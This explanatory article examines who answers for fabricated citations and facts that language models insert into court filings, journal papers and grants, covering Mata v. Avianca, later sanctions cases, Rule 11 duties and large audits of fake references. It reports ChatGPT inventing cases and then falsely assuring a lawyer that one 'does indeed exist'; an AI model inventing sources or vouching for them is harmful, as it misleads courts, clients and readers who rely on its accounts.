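# Accountability for fabricated claims in legal, scientific and grant documents drafted with language models

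## What a fabricated claim is and who handles it before it is filed

Lawyers, researchers and grant applicants now draft many of their documents with language models, programs such as ChatGPT that write text in reply to a typed request. That text may include invented court cases, articles or witness testimony that read just like the true material around them. Researchers call such output a hallucination. An invented item presented as real in a document is a fabricated claim, whether a model or a person made it up. Courts cannot fine or disbar a language model, so courts, journals and funders have had to work out which person is responsible for the claim. *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, made the problem famous.

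### Mata v. Avianca

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that allows two years to sue over injuries on international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy suspends that time limit. He had always worked in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he took to be a kind of "super search engine".

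Schwartz later handed over his prompts, and Judge P. Kevin Castel quoted them in *Mata v. Avianca*. The first told ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" ("tolled" means paused). ChatGPT replied with general statements and no cases. Schwartz then asked for supporting case law, for "specific holdings", and for more cases. He never asked in this exchange whether the argument was any good. ChatGPT generated six decisions that no court had issued, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 ruling of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

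Schwartz had no license to practice in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief and filed it on March 1 under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but had not read any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them. LoDuca passed their filing to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but neither lawyer withdrew the brief. In April the court ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions, and he got extra time by falsely saying that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On April 25 LoDuca filed the excerpts ChatGPT had generated, describing them as what was available from an "online database". By then Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* himself and failed to find it. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist", but his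 accounts of when he asked conflict.

The first admission came on May 25, after the court had ordered LoDuca to explain why it should not punish him. On June 22 Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He imposed a single $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He also dismissed Mata's suit because it was filed too late. Castel mostly criticized what the lawyers did in the weeks after the filing. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had owned up in March or April.

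In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled that in 2023 he had expected the story to keep lawyers from making the same mistake. It didn't, and by June 2026 the scholar Damien Charlotin had recorded 1,058 American cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

### How a model comes to write a citation

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next fragment of text, which is a word or part of one. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The program picks one of the likelier fragments, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No step checks the text against a list of real cases. If a famous decision appears thousands of times in the training text, always with the same citation, the model will very probably reproduce the citation correctly. It is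 less likely to do so for an obscure decision, which may hardly appear in the training text.

Legal citations have a regular form: two names, a volume number, the abbreviation of a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. A model learns this form easily, but it may not have learned which name goes with which number. It can still fill in the form, and the result reads as smoothly as a true citation. *Varghese* had a docket number, a page in the Federal Reporter and a panel of three real judges, but the docket number and the page belonged to two other cases, and one of the judges sat on a different appeals court. The opinion began with a claim for the wrongful death of George Varghese, then turned to the grievances of Anish Varghese, who had been unable to board an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". A current model would probably write a more coherent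 fake, with fewer signs to alert a reader. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the case existed, the answer came from the same process of prediction, so it was not an independent check.

Many products now add retrieval. Before answering, the system searches a collection of documents, such as the web or a case-law database, and places the passages it finds in the model's input. The model can then copy real names and sentences, and the user usually gets a link to open. This helps a good deal with invented sources, but the model still composes the answer by prediction. It can put quotation marks around words that are not in the passage, or state the opposite of what a court held. The search can also miss the right document. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools with retrieval. The study tested earlier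 versions of these products, and current ones may do better.

They can still fail badly, as the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer in a drug case, had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, the AI tool on the legal research service Westlaw, and then spent six hours supplementing the draft it generated. The authorities the judges queried were all genuine, but three quotations did not appear in the sources Howe cited for them, and his briefs misdescribed two precedents.

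### Four kinds of fabricated content

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts these errors into five categories for court filings alone. Four are enough to cover law, journals and grants together, since each category needs a different kind of check.

**A source that does not exist** is also called a fabricated reference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gives the example of an article on "avatar-based interaction" by John Smith and Jane Doe. The journal is real, but the cited volume contains no such article. A related case is the hybrid, which combines the name of one court decision with the number of another. *CiteAudit* (2026) defines a scholarly reference as hallucinated if no authoritative record matches all its essential details, such as title, authors, venue and year. Taken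 literally, that would count a genuine reference with one wrong digit in the year as hallucinated, so the paper treats minor formatting errors separately. People mistyped citations long before they had chatbots, so telling errors from fabrications takes some judgment. The useful test is whether a reader can still tell which real source the writer meant.

**A false quotation from a real source.** Howe's brief quoted *United States v. Washington*, a real decision, as holding that "simply facilitating the offense" was not enough to justify a heavier sentence, but the decision does not contain the quoted words.

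A **misattributed source** is a real source cited for a claim it does not contain. The same brief cited *Washington* as reversing an increase in the defendant's sentencing level, but the court had upheld the increase.

Some fabricated claims are invented facts or data. Stephen Aarons, a defense lawyer in New Mexico, gave ChatGPT a transcript and other materials from a murder trial and asked for a summary. His brief to the state's highest court then contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist, including a description of a shooter in "dark pants and a white shirt" (Scarcella, 2026, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*). In a scientific paper, the equivalent would be a measurement nobody took. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists invented clinical details among the risks in medicine.

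A lookup, meaning a search for the citation in a database, catches sources that do not exist and hybrids of two real cases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that the checker needs the text of the opinion to catch the rest. A text search then shows whether a quotation appears in the opinion. To catch a misattributed source, the checker has to read it, because the citation is correct and only the description is wrong. An invented fact may have no published source, so someone has to check the trial transcript or the laboratory notebook, and an outsider may have neither.

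Even the easy check, searching a database for the case, can mislead. Databases are incomplete, and when Schwartz could not find a case, he told himself that it might be unpublished. A search can also find a fake case. Castel attached the text of *Varghese* to his order as a warning, and both Westlaw and its competitor Lexis added it to their databases like any other text, with links from its citations to other fake cases. They removed it within days.

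Published error rates depend on which kinds of fabrication the researchers counted. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model and found that GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57% of its citations. They counted only fabrications that a lookup can catch, and they call the result a lower bound. Fabrications that a lookup misses may be becoming more common. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's remark that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of law.

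### One draft and the people who handle it

Several people usually handle a fabricated claim before it reaches a judge. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute, the lawyers described the whole sequence under oath.

The first companies involved are the developer, which trains the model, and the vendor, which sells a product built on one. The ABA Journal reported that Trent Copeland, a lawyer at the firm Ellis George, used Google's Gemini and two Thomson Reuters products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. He prompted the tools for an outline of a brief and sent the result to colleagues at a second firm, K&L Gates, without telling them where it came from. They worked the material into the brief, which was filed without anyone at either firm checking the citations.

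The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed as special master to settle disputes over evidence. Opponents often catch false citations first, as Avianca's lawyers did, but here both sides filed at the same time, so State Farm had no chance to check the brief beforehand. Wilner found the passages persuasive, looked up the decisions they cited and could not find two of them. When he emailed the lawyers, they thanked him for catching the two citations, which they said had been "inadvertently included", and sent a revised brief without them. It still contained about half a dozen other errors. The lawyers disclosed their use of AI only after a formal order. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, Wilner (2025) counted about nine faulty citations among 27 and admitted that he had almost cited the fake authorities in an order of his own.

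Only Copeland knew that the outline needed special care, and he passed it to his colleagues without warning them. Wilner wrote that this put them "in harm's way", but he did not excuse them, because they had neither checked the research nor asked about it.

A scientific paper similarly passes from the co-author who prompts the model to the other co-authors, the one who submits the manuscript, the reviewers and the editor. The last to handle a grant application are the lead applicant, the university and the funder's panel. Reviewers did not catch the Smith and Doe reference.

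People and companies in such a chain can be responsible, accountable or liable for a false claim. Responsibility, in the loose sense, belongs to everyone whose act or omission contributed to the claim. Accountability is narrower. The accountable person must explain the document's content and bear the consequences if it is false. Liability is a legal obligation to pay for or otherwise remedy a harm. In *Lacey*, two firms shared the responsibility, as did Google and Thomson Reuters if causes are counted generously. The lawyers were accountable, and they gave sworn explanations and appeared at a hearing. The two firms were liable and had to pay State Farm $31,100, most of it to cover the special master's fees. Wilner did not penalize any individual lawyer or order the makers of the tools to do anything.

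He also threw out the briefs and denied their request for evidence. The client, Jackie Lacey, was "clearly not at fault", he wrote, but would bear the loss anyway. A person can suffer the consequences of a fabricated claim without being responsible, accountable or liable for it.

### The ladder of fault

How severe the consequences are depends largely on the accountable person's state of mind, which lawyers grade from honest error up to intent. A reader can learn almost nothing about that state of mind from the citation itself. The citation to *Varghese*, for example, could appear in a brief in exactly the same words under different facts.

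If a reputable legal publisher had reported the case and the lawyer had reasonably relied on the report, the mistake would be an honest error, because the lawyer took proper care and was still wrong. Charlotin's database records a similar error in *Gharavi v. Google*, where a lawyer's declaration cited a nonexistent Wisconsin case that Bloomberg Law had reported. In January 2026 the court found the mistake inadvertent and declined to impose sanctions. Aarons also called his invented witnesses "an honest mistake". He may well have been sincere, but he had not verified the summary, and the New Mexico court held him in contempt and fined him $5,000.

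A lawyer who got *Varghese* from ChatGPT in early 2023, did not know that the program could invent cases, and checked most of the brief but missed this one would be negligent, meaning that they failed to take reasonable care. Checking nothing, in an unfamiliar field, when free websites would have shown within a minute whether the case existed, would be gross negligence. The boundary between gross negligence and bad faith is not firm. Castel accepted that an inadequate inquiry might be merely unreasonable, but he treated LoDuca's signing after no inquiry as bad faith.

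Recklessness means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, as when a lawyer who has heard that chatbots invent cases files *Varghese* unchecked. In March 2023 a lawyer could believably plead ignorance of that risk. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, wrote that if ignorance of the risks was ever an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". One of the New Mexico justices asked Aarons whether he watched the news. Strictly speaking, a lawyer who ought to have known is still different from one who knew, but judges have become much less willing to believe that a lawyer did not know.

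A lawyer acts with knowledge when relying on a case despite being aware that it is not real. Schwartz never admitted to this, but Castel found that he had knowledge under the doctrine of conscious avoidance, which treats people as knowing something if they see a high probability that it is true and deliberately avoid confirming it. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* without success and had read Avianca's statement that the case could not be found. His position worsened between March and April, although the citation stayed the same.

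Intent would require a lawyer who wants to deceive the court, perhaps one who asks a model for a convincing fake because no real decision helps. Judge Castel did not find such intent behind the fake *Varghese* decision. He compared it with *United States v. Reich*, a case from before chatbots in which a lawyer forged a magistrate judge's order and circulated it, and his opponent was deceived and withdrew a pending application.

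## How invented sources are detected and how many there are

Schwartz, Howe and Aarons were caught because someone checked what they had filed. Most documents are never checked that carefully, so the known cases give little idea of how common fabricated claims are. To find out, researchers have used software to check millions of scientific papers. Papers are well suited to this because they list their sources in a standard format and large databases record which papers exist. For court filings, the main record is a list of cases in which a judge noticed something wrong.

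### Looking up 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. Three hold preprints, papers that authors post without waiting for peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles, and the researchers sampled a random tenth of those published since 2020.

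Their software extracted the title from each reference and searched for a similar one in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogs of scholarly work. It found a match for 95.1% of the references. Most of the rest were not fabricated either. When the researchers checked them by hand, they usually found that the software had misread the title or that the source was not an academic work. They therefore had a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove the non-academic sources, which left 2.33% unmatched. Then they cleaned up the remaining titles and searched again, which left 1.54%. Finally, they searched for the remaining references on Google Scholar and accepted a reference as real if it had a clear record there or if several papers cited a work with the same title.

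Some real references fail all of these steps, for example because no database covers the journal. To allow for these, Zhao and colleagues looked at the years before ChatGPT, when the unmatched share was roughly flat, and treated that level as the ordinary rate of error. If 1% of references had gone unmatched in 2022 and 1.3% did so now, they would put the fabricated share at 0.3%. The actual calculation is a regression, but the idea is the same. The method estimates how many references in an archive are fabricated without identifying them, so nobody could use it to accuse an author.

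The subtraction assumes that ordinary errors would have stayed at their old rate. That could be wrong if, for example, authors had begun to cite more sources that the databases do not cover. But such gaps would not easily explain why the arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), or why the same holds for individual papers.

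By August 2025 the estimated share of fabricated references was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. PubMed Central has one of the lower rates, but it is so large that it accounts for 8,140 of the roughly 12,700 fabricated references estimated for that month. Assuming that the trend held until December, the four archives received 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT came out. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the rise is due to newer AI research assistants, which search the web and generate citations automatically.

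Invented references typically appear one or two at a time in a mostly sound list. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This is probably because authors accepted a mixture of good and bad suggestions from a model and did not check them all.

Inexperienced authors and small teams produce a disproportionate share of fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues looked at each paper's last author, who in many fields is the senior one. On arXiv, last authors whose papers contained fabricated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors; in PubMed Central, they had published 27% fewer. By 2025 they had largely caught up in output, so the people most likely to introduce fabricated references were also writing much more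 than before. Credit for fabricated references tends to go to well-known researchers. When the named researcher exists, that person has on average 69% more publications than researchers named in real references from the same month and field.

Neither arXiv's moderators nor journals stop most fabricated references. The moderators screen submissions but do not check reference lists. By August 2025, 2.2% of references in the manuscripts they rejected were fabricated, several times the rate in those they accepted. But they accepted far more papers than they rejected, so 78.8% of the fabricated references got through. Zhao and colleagues also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. That figure excludes manuscripts that every journal rejected, so peer review may do somewhat better than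 it suggests.

### Why other audits give other numbers

In May 2026 the medical journal *The Lancet* published another audit of PubMed Central, *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta et al., 2026). It found that one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 had at least one fabricated reference, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023.

One in 277, or 0.36%, is a share of papers, while Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% is a share of references. The PubMed Central papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means nearly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. In more than three years of papers, they identified 4,046 fabricated references, about half the number Zhao and colleagues estimate for August 2025 alone.

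Much of this gap probably arises because the *Lancet* audit checked only references with a PubMed number. PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, gives every article a number. The audit's software retrieved the article with that number and compared it with the reference. Mismatches went through several filters, including a language model that set aside harmless differences such as shortened titles. The software then searched four databases for the remaining references, and counted a reference as fabricated only if it appeared in none of them. Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed number because, they said, most were websites, books and similar sources. But an article that does not exist has no PubMed number, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if it carried another article's number. That does happen. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy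 of ChatGPT-5*, which tested the model on questions about orthopaedic guidelines, 37% of references had an error in the PubMed number. Still, many fabricated references presumably carry no number, and the audit did not examine those.

Topaz and colleagues had three reviewers check 500 entries without knowing the system's verdict, and found that the system was right 91% of the time when it called a reference fabricated. They did not measure how many fakes it missed, so their total is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if some of their excess consists of real but obscure works. Both groups found the same steep rise from mid-2024.

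Two smaller studies relied on people to confirm each fake. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from six conferences on language technology held in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged 2,950 papers with a suspicious reference, and the researchers then searched for the cited works themselves. They confirmed that 295 papers had at least one fabricated reference, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At the latest conference, EMNLP 2025, 3.7% of papers had at least one. The researchers stopped checking a paper after finding one fake, so their results can't be used to calculate a rate per reference. They also considered only references that mentioned arXiv or the field's own conferences.

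In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) did the same for research on computing education. They confirmed that 30 of 464 suspicious references, in 14 papers, were fabricated. At the field's main symposium, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Of the 30, 13 were invented outright and 17 were hybrids that joined a real title to authors who had not written the paper. Zhao and colleagues' software searches only for the title, so it would count a hybrid as real, but they believe hybrids are few compared with their totals. The computing education study does not settle whether they are right, because Denny and colleagues looked for references with the wrong authors and so were bound to find more hybrids.

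| Audit | What it examined | What counts as fabricated | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | All academic references in four archives | Rise in unmatched titles above the pre-2023 level | 0.21% to 1.91% of references (August 2025) |
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central references with a PubMed number | A title that none of four databases contains | 0.36% of papers (early 2026) |
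| Sakai and colleagues | References to arXiv and language technology conferences | No such work found by hand, or two or more key details wrong | 3.7% of papers (EMNLP 2025) |
| Denny and colleagues | Suspicious references in computing education papers | Invented details confirmed by hand, including false authors on a real title | 2.3% of papers (2026 symposium) |

All these rates are far below the rate at which models invent sources when asked for them. In the orthopaedic test, ChatGPT-5 invented 7.13% of 2,736 references. The share that reaches print is much smaller because authors find many of their references without a model, and some authors check the ones a model suggests.

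### Counting court decisions

The best-known count of invented citations in law starts from what judges write, because nobody has a full list of the citations in court filings worldwide. Damien Charlotin began this database in April 2025, and it contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material hallucinated by a model. He also includes a few decisions in which the use of AI was only alleged, which he calls a judgment call. He leaves out accusations that no court took up and the wider set of false citations that no decision links to AI. The entries cover false quotations, misdescribed decisions and repealed laws as well as invented cases, and some involve people other than lawyers. A German court cut an expert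 witness's fee to nothing over a fabricated submission, and Colombia's supreme court quashed a judge's order that contained false quotations.

Many entries involve no penalty because the court only issued a warning or pointed out the error. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analyzed the database in October 2026, when it held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. The database recorded a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases.

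Other trackers count differently. Law360 Canada reported 211 nonexistent cases in 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and March 2026, so counting citations instead of decisions nearly doubles the Canadian total. The British list that Lee (2026) describes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* reached 100 entries in October, but it includes suspected and disputed incidents.

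Charlotin's quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376. He largely credits better models and tools, and he may be right, but the later figures are probably incomplete. At the end of December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the database's total as 712. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the November total of 2,334 leaves 944 from earlier years. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, as seems likely, Charlotin found more than 200 of those 944 after 2025 ended. The 2026 figures should grow in the same way, especially for the most recent quarters.

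Charlotin told Robert that, all things considered, he does not think there are that many cases. They are surely few compared with the number of documents courts receive. But nobody knows how many filings lawyers draft with AI or how many false citations go unnoticed, so the database cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

The same caution applies to who gets caught. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn looked up the firms in 114 American cases from the database that involved lawyers, covering June 2023 to early October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and offices were solo practices, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defense in 31%. Courts or lawyers named the AI tool in only 34 cases, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT.

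A lawyer working alone has no colleague to check a brief and may not be able to afford a good research service, so the pattern is believable. But small practices make up much of the American profession, and they would fill much of the list even if all lawyers erred equally often. Large firms also have more staff to find and withdraw a false citation before the judge writes about it, which may keep it off the list. Pfefferkorn left out 160 cases of people representing themselves, which were already the majority. Such cases made up 59% of the American entries in Vaquill's count a year later and 64% of Lee's British list.

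### How far to trust a flag

A journal or court could run every document it receives through a reference checker. Suppose 0.27% of references are fabricated, as in PubMed Central, and the checker flags 90% of the fabricated references and 1% of the real ones. Among 100,000 references, 270 are fabricated, and the checker flags 243 of them. It also flags about 997 of the 99,730 real ones, so only about one in five of its roughly 1,240 flags is correct.

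Let *p* be the share of references that are fabricated, *s* the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* the share of real references that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is then

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Even if the checker caught every fake, only 21% of its flags would be correct, which is barely an improvement. Reducing false alarms helps far more. If *f* fell from 1% to 0.1%, about 71% of flags would be correct. The proportion also depends on where the checker is used. The original checker would be correct in 64% of its flags on SSRN, where the fabricated share is 1.91%.

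If a checker wrongly flags 1% of real references, and its mistakes are independent of each other, a paper with 50 real references has about a 40% chance of getting at least one flag. A journal that automatically rejected flagged papers would turn away that share of such papers.

The first pass of a real search can do worse than this imaginary checker. Only a tenth of the papers that Sakai and colleagues flagged contained a fabricated reference. Among papers with a single flagged reference, only 5.45% did. Several flags in one paper are much better evidence, and all ten papers with nine or more flags contained a fabricated reference. But a conference that checked only papers with four or more flags would have found just 59 of the 295 papers with fabricated references, because most affected papers have only one or two.

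Some false alarms come from errors in the databases. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the records of the ACM, the computing society that publishes the papers. Of these, 229 were correct in the published PDF but garbled in the ACM's data. Repeated filtering can make flags fairly reliable, and Topaz and colleagues reached 91% accuracy in theirs. Even then, about one in eleven flags would be wrong, which is too many to justify a penalty without a human check.

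Someone other than the person under suspicion should do that check. In an Indiana case in Charlotin's database, the court allowed a plaintiff to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained further hallucinations.

Confirming that a reference is fake does not show how it got into the paper. Sakai and colleagues argue that a fake reference should not lead to immediate penalties, since authors may have copied it from Google Scholar or imported it with reference management software. They would ask for a correction when a paper has only a few such references, and give authors a tool to check their references before submitting. This is a good reason not to assume that an author used a chatbot. It is weaker as an excuse because, as they concede, an author who copied a fake reference had not consulted the original source.

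### What the checks miss

The scientific audits only check whether cited sources exist, so they miss misattributed sources and invented facts. Zhao and colleagues believe that misattributed sources are more common than the nonexistent ones they counted, and reliable ways of detecting them are still in development. Charlotin's database includes some misattributed sources because judges read the decisions that lawyers cite to them. Few peer reviewers could read every source cited in a paper with 50 references.

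The lookups are also becoming less reliable. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly a 2024 conference paper by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang. The conference published no such paper, yet at least two later papers cite it. A search engine that builds its records partly from reference lists can create an entry for an invented work once a published paper cites it, much as Westlaw and Lexis did with *Varghese*. Zhao and colleagues found that references to works that appear on Google Scholar only as citations have increased steeply since 2024 in all four archives.

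Even a careful author who searches for a title may therefore find it and wrongly conclude that the paper exists. Models may repeat the error, since developers often train them on the same open-access papers. Zhao and colleagues' final step has the same weakness. They accepted a title as real if several papers cited it, so a fabricated reference that enough authors had copied would have passed.

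## What a lawyer vouches for by signing a court filing

A lawyer who signs a paper in a federal trial court certifies that they have looked into the matter as carefully as the circumstances required. The signature does not guarantee that everything in the paper is true, so American law makes some allowance for a careful lawyer who is fooled by a fake case.

### Rule 11

*Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in the federal trial courts, requires at least one lawyer to sign every written motion or other paper. People without a lawyer sign for themselves. The signer certifies, "to the best of the person's knowledge, information, and belief", that the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay. The signer also certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a reasonable case for changing it, that its factual claims have evidence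 behind them or probably will after further investigation, and that any denials of the other side's claims have a proper basis.

A lawyer certifies a paper again by relying on it later, for example at a hearing. A lawyer who innocently cites a fake case in a filing therefore breaks the rule by continuing to rely on the case after learning it is fake.

The original rule asked only for good faith. In 1983 the committee that drafts the rules added a requirement that lawyers make a reasonable inquiry. A judge now asks what it was reasonable to believe when the lawyer filed the paper, so a sincere belief is not enough. The committee later wrote that it wanted to eliminate the "empty-head pure-heart" excuse. What counts as reasonable depends on how much time the lawyer had, whether the facts had to come from the client, whether the legal position was plausible, and whether the lawyer relied on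 another lawyer.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991) shows how the test works. Business Guides published trade directories and planted small errors in them to catch copyists. In 1986 it sued a competitor, Chromatic, alleging that ten of these errors appeared in Chromatic's directory. The judge's law clerk spent an hour telephoning the businesses listed and found that nine of the ten entries contained no error, so the matches were not evidence of copying. A magistrate judge excused the publisher's law firm for the first filing because it believed the matter was urgent and relied on a sophisticated client for the facts. But he did not excuse the firm for failing to investigate the other seven accusations after the client had withdrawn three following a few minutes of checking.

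A lawyer may get help with an inquiry but remains responsible for it. Justice Antonin Scalia (1989), in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group*, wrote that the signing lawyer cannot leave the checking to "some trusted subordinate" or a partner, because by signing, the lawyer tells the court that he "personally has applied his own judgment". Scalia concluded that courts could punish only the individual signer. A 1993 amendment made law firms share the responsibility in most cases, but the committee kept the principle that signers cannot delegate their own duty.

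If a lawyer cannot delegate this judgment to a partner, it is hard to see how they could delegate it to a program. Relying on another lawyer can sometimes make an inquiry reasonable, but that lawyer owes duties to the court and can lose their license. Relying on a language model is different, even if it is a good research tool, because it has no license or duties to the court and the lawyer still needs to check its answer.

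### Competence and candor

Lawyers also owe professional duties under state rules, most of which follow a model written by the American Bar Association (ABA). Competence means having the knowledge and taking the care that the work requires. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) explains that this includes understanding the risks of the technology a lawyer uses. A lawyer can breach this duty without suspecting that anything is wrong. Candor means not knowingly making a false statement to a court and correcting any false statement already made, so it matters most once the lawyer has discovered an error.

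In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The committee wrote that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their tools can and cannot do, but need not become experts. How much they must check the output depends on the tool and the task. The committee suggested that output from a tool designed for legal work might need less checking, especially if the lawyer has used the tool before with good results. But for court filings, it said lawyers must review the output, including the citations and the analysis, and correct any errors before submitting it.

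The suggestion about specialized tools now looks doubtful, since Steven Howe used one of the best-known legal products in *United States v. Farris* and still filed false quotations. According to Calvert, the Sixth Circuit held in that case that competence and candor apply whatever tool a lawyer uses, and listed six steps lawyers should take when using AI. California's state bar had already advised in 2025 that a competent lawyer must find and remove a model's false results and also think critically about what is left.

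### Three appeals courts in 2026

Rule 11 does not govern appeals, so appeals courts have had to rely on other rules. The Sixth Circuit gave the fullest account of its reasons in March 2026, in a case that began when Glenn Whiting sued over a 2022 fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee. His lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, filed briefs in three appeals that contained more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. The court ordered them to say who had written the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. They refused, partly on the ground that the court's clerk had signed the order instead of a judge. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court never expressly found that AI had produced the fakes.

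The court's reasoning did not depend on such a finding. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge John K. Bush (2026) applied a rule that lets appeals courts penalize frivolous appeals, which are those with no reasonable basis. Some appeals are frivolous because no argument could have won them. Bush held that an appeal can also be "frivolous as argued" if the lawyers made baseless arguments when better ones were available. He reasoned that judges depend on the parties to frame the issues and should not have to construct a client's best possible case before penalizing the lawyer. An invented decision is not law, so an argument that relies on one has no basis. Bush adopted the standard from *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California decision, that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally "read and verified".

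A month earlier, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, had penalized Heather Hersh for a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The appeal challenged a Rule 11 penalty that a trial judge had imposed on Hersh's colleague Shawn Jaffer for suing without a proper investigation, and several of the fabricated quotations concerned when courts may impose such penalties. The Fifth Circuit set aside Jaffer's penalty in January and fined Hersh in February.

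The clients also won in the Ninth Circuit's *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), an asylum case. Their lawyer, Mike Sethi, had signed briefs written by a law graduate who was not yet licensed, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases they cited. Two of the cases did not exist. Sethi's firm prohibited AI, and he said he had not known of any being used. The judges considered this irrelevant because the violation was signing and filing the briefs, however they were drafted. They added that a competent lawyer must "read and reason", not just confirm that a case exists and is on roughly the right subject.

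The courts treated an accurate brief as something a lawyer owes the court even when the client is in the right. Hersh and Sethi would have had a good defense if the duty were only to avoid bringing hopeless cases.

The lawyers in *Lnu* also breached their duty of candor. Sethi called the fake cases typographical errors and asked to replace "Eduardo v. Garland" with *Udo v. Garland*, and "Lay v. Holder" with *Lai v. Holder*. The real cases had quite different page numbers and did not support the main points for which he had cited the fake ones. At the hearing, his colleague William Rounds told the judges three times that AI had not been used, then conceded minutes later that it might have been. The Ninth Circuit held that candor includes admitting uncertainty. A lawyer who discovers a hallucination in a brief must immediately tell the court and the other side what kind of error it is and how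 it got there. Quietly substituting a real case is not enough, because the lawyer has still not withdrawn the claim that the fake one existed. NWSidebar reports that a court was satisfied when a firm in Oregon promptly admitted to two fake citations and took steps to put things right.

### The English judgment

English judges reached much the same position without relying on a signature. The High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025) dealt with two cases together. In the first, the barrister Sarah Forey had cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim against a London council. In the second, a solicitor had relied on legal research done by his client, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court acted under its power, described in Stephenson Harwood's *Law and error*, to enforce the duties lawyers owe it.

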